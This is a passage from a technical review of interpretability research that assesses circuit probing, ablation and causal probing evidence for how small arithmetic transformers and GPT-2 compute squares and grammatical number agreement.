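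Circuit probing's results are consistent with this account. Its accuracy on $a^2$ rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. The model's accuracy on new pairs rose slowly until about that point, then climbed quickly and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. A linear probe could read $a^2$ perfectly almost from the beginning, so its accuracy didn't indicate when the circuit formed. Boundless DAS also showed that $a^2$, but not $b^2$, gained influence over the answer during training.

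Circuit probing requires much less knowledge for this purpose than Nanda and colleagues' measures, which depend on the key frequencies of the finished model. A researcher can train a new mask at any point, using only labels for $a^2$. However, neither approach predicts when the model will start to generalise.

This experiment also gives better evidence than the first that the attention block helps compute the squares. A model that only squares its inputs does not need to distinguish 2 from 111, so it could give them the same embedding and use attention only to move the result. In $a^2 + b$, both inputs use the same embeddings, and 2 and 111 give different answers as values of $b$. Their embeddings must therefore differ, and the circuit in the attention block has to discard the difference when it processes $a$.

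### Removing one variable and sparing another

Lepori and colleagues tested whether both tasks in the second experiment use the same circuit to compute the remainder of $a$. They removed circuits they had found on one task and measured accuracy on both. Decoding cannot answer this question because it can show only that both tasks involve the remainder.

| Circuit removed | Task 1 accuracy (%) | Task 2 accuracy (%) |
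|---|---|---|
| Remainder of $a$, found on task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Remainder of $b$, used only in task 1 | 3.2 | 28.1 |
| Remainder of $a$, found on task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Remainder of $c$, used only in task 2 | 48 | 4.8 |

Removing the circuit for $b$ ruined task 1 but left some ability on task 2, and removing the circuit for $c$ did the reverse. Removing either circuit for $a$ ruined both tasks. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model reuses one computation of the shared variable $a$ in both tasks and keeps the computations of $b$ and $c$ at least partly separate.

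The results for $b$ and $c$ are the best ablation evidence in the arithmetic experiments, because each removal is tested on a task that it should not affect as well as one that it should. A removal that simply broke the model would have lowered both scores equally. However, the score of 28.1% on a task that does not use $b$ implies that removing $b$ still did a lot of damage to that task. Lepori and colleagues also confined the removals to one weight matrix, which they chose after comparing the circuits. Repeating the test on newly trained models, with the matrix chosen in advance, would make the result more convincing.

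The evidence for a shared computation is weaker, because both scores would also have fallen to about 4% if removing the circuit for $a$ had merely broken the model.

The other methods did not reveal this structure. Amnesic probing failed to show that the unshared variables were separate. With counterfactual embeddings, the model kept its original answer at most 2.5% of the time, even when the alteration targeted the irrelevant variable and so should not have changed the answer. It gave the answer matching the new value at most 3% of the time.

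### How much the ablations prove

In the first experiment, removing a circuit reduced accuracy from 100% to less than 1%. This result isn't decisive, because each circuit contains about 53% of the parameters, and removing any half of a model's only attention block would probably ruin the model. Lepori and colleagues report no comparison with random parameter sets of the same size for the arithmetic models.

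The random-neuron comparison used for GPT-2 would not work here because it draws neurons from outside the circuit. When the circuit fills more than half the block, too few neurons remain to form a random set of the same size. Random sets could have been drawn from the whole block instead, although they would overlap heavily with the circuit.

The result is hard to interpret because every answer in the task depends on both squares. A model that lost only $a^2$ would have to guess, just like one that lost everything, so accuracy near 1% doesn't show which happened.

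This problem occurs in practice. In the third experiment, accuracy collapsed after the supposed circuit for the unused $b^2$ was removed. The mask probably kept neurons that carry $b$, since those would score about 50% on the decoding test. The model cannot compute $a^2 + b$ without those neurons.

Lepori and colleagues reply that the decoding test had already failed for $b^2$, so nobody should expect to predict the effect of removing those neurons. This rule is reasonable and gives the right result here, but its results depend heavily on the decoding score that researchers choose as the pass mark. A score of 75% would be harder to classify than 99% or 54.9%, and the paper gives no general cut-off.

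### Erasing a value and changing it

Some of these difficulties arise whenever researchers delete information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that erase a variable with methods that change its value. Its main example was BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ... the door", BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The researchers altered the subject's grammatical number in BERT's activations, then used separately trained probes to check the result.

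Each method received two scores from 0 to 1. Completeness measures how fully the method erased or changed the subject's grammatical number. Selectivity measures how well it preserved the number of the nearby noun "keys", which it should have left alone.

In BERT's last layer, the two erasing methods scored about 0.3 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, a linear method that changes the value instead of erasing it, scored 1.00 and 0.72. It used the same trained classifiers as one of the erasing methods, so better classifiers cannot explain the gap in completeness. AlterRep also reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. BERT had only two verb forms to choose from, so damage alone would have left its accuracy near 50%. BERT was therefore following the changed grammatical number.

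Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure has an inherent problem. Changing "boy" to plural gives an activation like the one for "boys", but erasing its number gives an activation that corresponds to no real sentence, because every English noun has a number. The probes used to check the erasure were not trained on such activations, which may partly explain the low completeness scores.

An early workshop version of *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* mentioned this problem in its subtitle, as the "plight of nullifying interventions". The main findings of the version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 were instead that every method traded completeness against selectivity, and that nonlinear methods were almost always more reliable than linear ones. Their comparison did not include LEACE, the eraser used in the arithmetic experiments. *Improving Causal Interventions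 in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that LEACE removes information in a more targeted way than an older method, one of the two that Canby and colleagues had tested in BERT.

Changing a value can also cause unintended damage. Methods that used gradient descent to change a nonlinear probe's output scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness in BERT's last layer, but only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity. Counterfactual embeddings work in much the same way, and in the arithmetic models they changed the probe's output but ruined the model's answer.

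Ablating a circuit has the same weakness as erasure, because it makes the block add an update that it might never produce on a real input. Boundless DAS avoids this problem by swapping in values from real inputs. Its success rates on the first arithmetic model are therefore much stronger evidence that the model uses the squares than the sharp drop in accuracy after ablation is.

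## What the method found in GPT-2

In their last experiment, Lepori and colleagues moved from arithmetic to English. They could not run boundless DAS because they lacked a complete causal graph. The evidence that GPT-2 uses a variable therefore comes from ablation, which has weaknesses, and from other researchers' findings using different methods.

### The sentences and the controls

The experiment covers two grammatical rules, which the team had also studied in *Break It Down*. Subject-verb agreement requires a verb to match its subject in number, as in "The keys are on the table". Reflexive agreement requires a pronoun such as "themselves" to match the noun it refers to, as in "The consultants injured themselves".

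Every test sentence also contains a distractor, a noun that should not affect the answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the distractor is "cabinet". A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong.

The sentence beginnings come from templates that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen published in 2018. For each rule, Lepori and colleagues trained masks on 2,000 beginnings and tested them on 1,000 others. For reflexives, the labels showed whether the noun that the pronoun refers to is singular or plural.

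After removing a circuit, the researchers compared the model's scores for "is" and "are". For reflexives, they compared "themselves" with "himself" and then with "herself". The model passed if the grammatical form scored higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They also tested sentences with two distractors, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives", which they had not used to train the masks.

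As a control, they removed five random sets of neurons, each as large as the circuit, from the rest of the block.

### Layer 6 of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and each contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block reduced accuracy the most for both rules. The drop was substantial on sentences with one distractor and on those with two, while removing random neurons did not reduce accuracy.

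The decoding test was much less selective. Circuits in most of the attention blocks could sort sentences by whether the right noun was singular or plural, so only ablation singled out layer 6. In the arithmetic models, by contrast, decoding separated the real variables from the false ones, and ablation often could not.

Lepori and colleagues also listed the 15 likeliest next tokens before and after the ablation. For "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" and "are" well above "was". Without the circuit, "was" and "is" ranked above "were", and "are" dropped off the list. For "The book from the executives", "were" and "are" replaced "was" and "is". The lists otherwise contained similar kinds of token, such as commas, "and" and "who", so the ablation had not disrupted the model's predictions in general.

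In both examples, the verbs that became more likely match the distractor, so the circuit may counteract a tendency to agree with the nearest noun. Two sentences are too few to establish this, but splitting the accuracy scores by whether the two nouns match in number would test it. A model that made verbs agree with the nearest noun would fail only when the nouns differ in number, whereas a model with no information about number would perform at chance on both kinds of sentence.

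The random control is useful but lenient. An attention block consists of several heads that gather information separately, and heads 0, 3 and 7 were the most important in the circuits for both rules. Random neurons from outside the circuit will often belong to less important heads. A stricter control would take the random neurons from the same three heads.

Not all studies using other methods point to layer 6. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) replaced the output of each head in GPT-2 Small with its output on a contrasting prompt, and found the strongest effect in layer 11, the last layer. But the prompts were mostly short, such as "Alice" and "Alice and Bob", with the verb immediately after the subject.

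That difference seems to matter. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) set single neurons to the values they would have had if the subject's number had been different. When the verb came straight after the subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end. Lepori and colleagues used sentences with words between the subject and verb, so their result fits this pattern reasonably well.

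Timkey and Linzen (2026) report a more awkward result in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* They studied four heads in GPT-2 Small that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. One of them, head 0 in layer 6, is also one of the three heads that stood out in circuit probing. They forced all four heads to attend only to the distractor noun, then checked which noun the model treated as the subject. After "The flower by the bed is", for example, "blooming" fits the subject, "flower", while "made" fits the distractor, "bed".

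A score of 1 means that the model behaves as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 means that it behaves as if the distractor were. The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Four random heads had a larger effect than the four specialised ones in 12% of simulated comparisons, too many to conclude that the specialised heads matter more. A second measure, based on all possible next words, narrowly favoured the specialised heads.

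Timkey and Linzen's result is compatible with the layer 6 result, because they tested the meaning of the word after the verb rather than the verb's number, and they redirected the heads' attention instead of removing neurons. But it shows that the model has other ways to identify the subject, even when heads that seem specialised for this attend to the wrong noun.

### Where the model reads a noun's number

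Before an attention block can pass on the subject's number, the model has to identify "keys" as plural. Lepori and colleagues looked for this step separately, using sentence beginnings such as "the farmer near the parents". They trained masks at the last noun, "parents", to sort updates by whether that noun was singular or plural. Then they removed the resulting circuit and tested whether the verb still agreed with "farmer".

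A block applies the same weights at every position, so if the circuit detects whether nouns in general are singular or plural, removing it should also stop the model from detecting the subject's number. Removing the circuit reduced subject-verb agreement accuracy almost to chance, while removing random neurons made little difference. The largest drop in GPT-2 Small came from layer 0's feed-forward block. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version with 24 layers, the largest drops came from the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 and 0.

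This is arguably the best evidence in the GPT-2 experiments, because the mask was trained on one noun and the ablation affected agreement with another. A circuit that only encoded information about distractors would not have this effect.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a similar division of labour for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model. Ten neurons at the subject's position strengthen the signal for its number, one attention head in layer 13 carries the signal to the last position, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb. Replacing this circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to its preference on that sentence.

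In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that a single head also carries most of the information about the subject's number in Gemma 2B. They could even flip the number of Spanish verbs using the direction that encodes number in English. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) report that the encoding in BERT likewise moves from the subject's position in the first layer to the verb's position in the last.

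However, the exact location may be an accident of training. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b relied mainly on two heads in layer 15 early in training and on the head in layer 13 later, though its accuracy hardly changed. The leading heads also differed between ten training runs of a smaller model. The importance of layer 6 is therefore probably specific to this copy of GPT-2 Small.

Linear probes give almost no information about location within the network, because in both sizes of GPT-2 they could decode grammatical number with near-perfect accuracy from the early layers onwards. This was true both of a noun's own number and of the number of a subject or referent earlier in the sentence.

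This result also complicates one of Lepori and colleagues' arguments. In GPT-2 Small, circuits in the feed-forward blocks became better at decoding the subject's number after layer 6. Feed-forward blocks cannot collect information from other positions, so Lepori and colleagues infer that the information needed to decode the number reaches the last position only after layer 6. But a linear probe could read the number there in earlier layers, so the activations must already have contained some information about it.

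One possible explanation is that attention first copies over *which* noun is the subject. The templates use few nouns, so a probe could memorise which ones are plural, much as probes memorised the squares of $b$ in the arithmetic model. Another is that the subject's number may already be there, but the earlier feed-forward blocks don't use it. The probe results cannot distinguish these explanations.

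### The missing circuit in GPT-2 Medium

The paper's abstract reports circuits for both rules in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, but the results support all of these except the one for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium. In that case, removing circuits caused only small drops in accuracy, at the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18. For reflexives in the same model, removing the circuit in layer 7's attention block lowered accuracy, while removing random neurons did not.

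Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, so that after one circuit is removed, the others still compute it. They did not test this by removing several circuits at once.

GPT-2 Medium does seem to represent grammatical number in a form that controls its verbs. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions in the activations that vary between sentences and also affect the choice of verb. In each of six models, including GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, a single direction in a late layer was enough to control that choice. Deleting it pushed agreement below chance, and reversing it made the wrong verb more probable than the right one. For "The key next to the cabinets", reversing it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

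Redundancy would explain how both results can be true. Late in the network, the residual stream's component along a direction includes what every earlier block added along it. If layers 7 and 18 both add the subject's number, removing one circuit leaves the other's contribution, but deleting the direction late in the network removes both. However, Schiffman selected directions by their effect on verbs, so a late direction may represent the model's choice of verb form rather than the subject's number.

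Finlayson and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that in larger versions of GPT-2, the neurons that affected agreement were spread over more layers, and the strongest effects in each layer were weaker. But size can't be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues often found one clearly dominant head in Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, like GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Medium's reflexive circuit is also concentrated enough to find by ablation.

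Another possibility is that later parts of the model compensate for the damage. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual heads in several models, though the repair was imperfect and noisy.

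Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is not a response to damage at all. Some later components always push against an earlier signal, and removing the signal removes the push. They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$, the strength of the earlier signal, is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. The first term doesn't depend on the signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight.

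If the signal adds 5 points to the right verb's score and a counterweight with $\gamma_r = -2$ takes away 2, removing the signal lowers the score by only 3, because the counterweight's effect disappears too. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 Small on a task about choosing the right name, seven followed this rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Counterweights could make a circuit look less important than its direct effect suggests, but they cannot explain the missing circuit by themselves. GPT-2 Medium still chose the right verbs after each ablation, so it must have got the subject's number from another source. That source could be another block, as Lepori and colleagues suggest, or duplicate neurons in the same block that the mask left out. Removing the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together would test the first possibility, and removing each whole attention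 block would help test the second.

### Whether different kinds of agreement share neurons

Both rules require the model to track whether an earlier noun is singular or plural, so one circuit could in principle serve both. Lepori and colleagues were surprised to find very little overlap between the two circuits in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, even though the same three heads were prominent in both.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues appear to disagree in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units that best distinguished the two versions. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, not a column of a weight matrix.

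The tests included three kinds of agreement: subject-verb, reflexive, and determiner-noun (as in "these books"). On average, units selected for one kind overlapped by 15% to 23% with those selected for the other kinds, and by only 6% to 8% with those selected for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Two random selections would overlap by about 1%.

These figures mean that more than three-quarters of the units are not shared, which is close to "very little overlap". More importantly, the two papers made different comparisons. Circuit probing compares singular with plural subjects before the verb appears, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared correct with incorrect sentences at the last token, usually after the error. The units they found may respond to a mismatch, or just to an unexpected word, without representing number.

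Kryvosheieva and colleagues' selection method would tend to miss a unit that represents only grammatical number, because it ignores the sign of each activation. If a unit were +1 after singular subjects and −1 after plural ones, its absolute value would be 1 in every sentence and could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

A control experiment gives some reason to suspect that the agreement units respond to more than agreement. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others that kept the sentence grammatical, the units that responded overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. They conclude that the agreement units are mainly syntactic, but 13% is close to 15%, the lowest overlap between units for different kinds of agreement.

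In an appendix, they searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which is closer to what circuit probing does. Agreement units were mostly in feed-forward blocks. Those for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the last layers, and those for reflexives were split between the first and last layers. These results don't necessarily conflict with an attention circuit in layer 6, because the block that carries the subject's number forward may not be where the model reacts to a wrong verb. The appendix doesn't show how much two kinds of agreement share within one attention block.

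The causal evidence for sharing is also limited. Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. These ablations show that the selected units matter for their own phenomenon, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether the shared units support several kinds of agreement. They describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

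Whether two circuits overlap also depends on the size of the unit being compared. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* that the circuits for languages with verb agreement share some attention heads. But two circuits can share a head and still use different neurons within it, as they appear to in GPT-2 Small.

The findings therefore do not conflict, though neither settles whether the two rules share a computation. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their search on separate halves of the data, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. Lepori and colleagues report no such baseline for GPT-2. If two masks trained for the same rule also overlapped little, the low overlap between rules would be weak evidence that the rules use separate circuits. A more direct test would be to remove the subject-verb circuit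 and measure accuracy on reflexives, then do the reverse, as Lepori and colleagues did for the two tasks in the arithmetic model.
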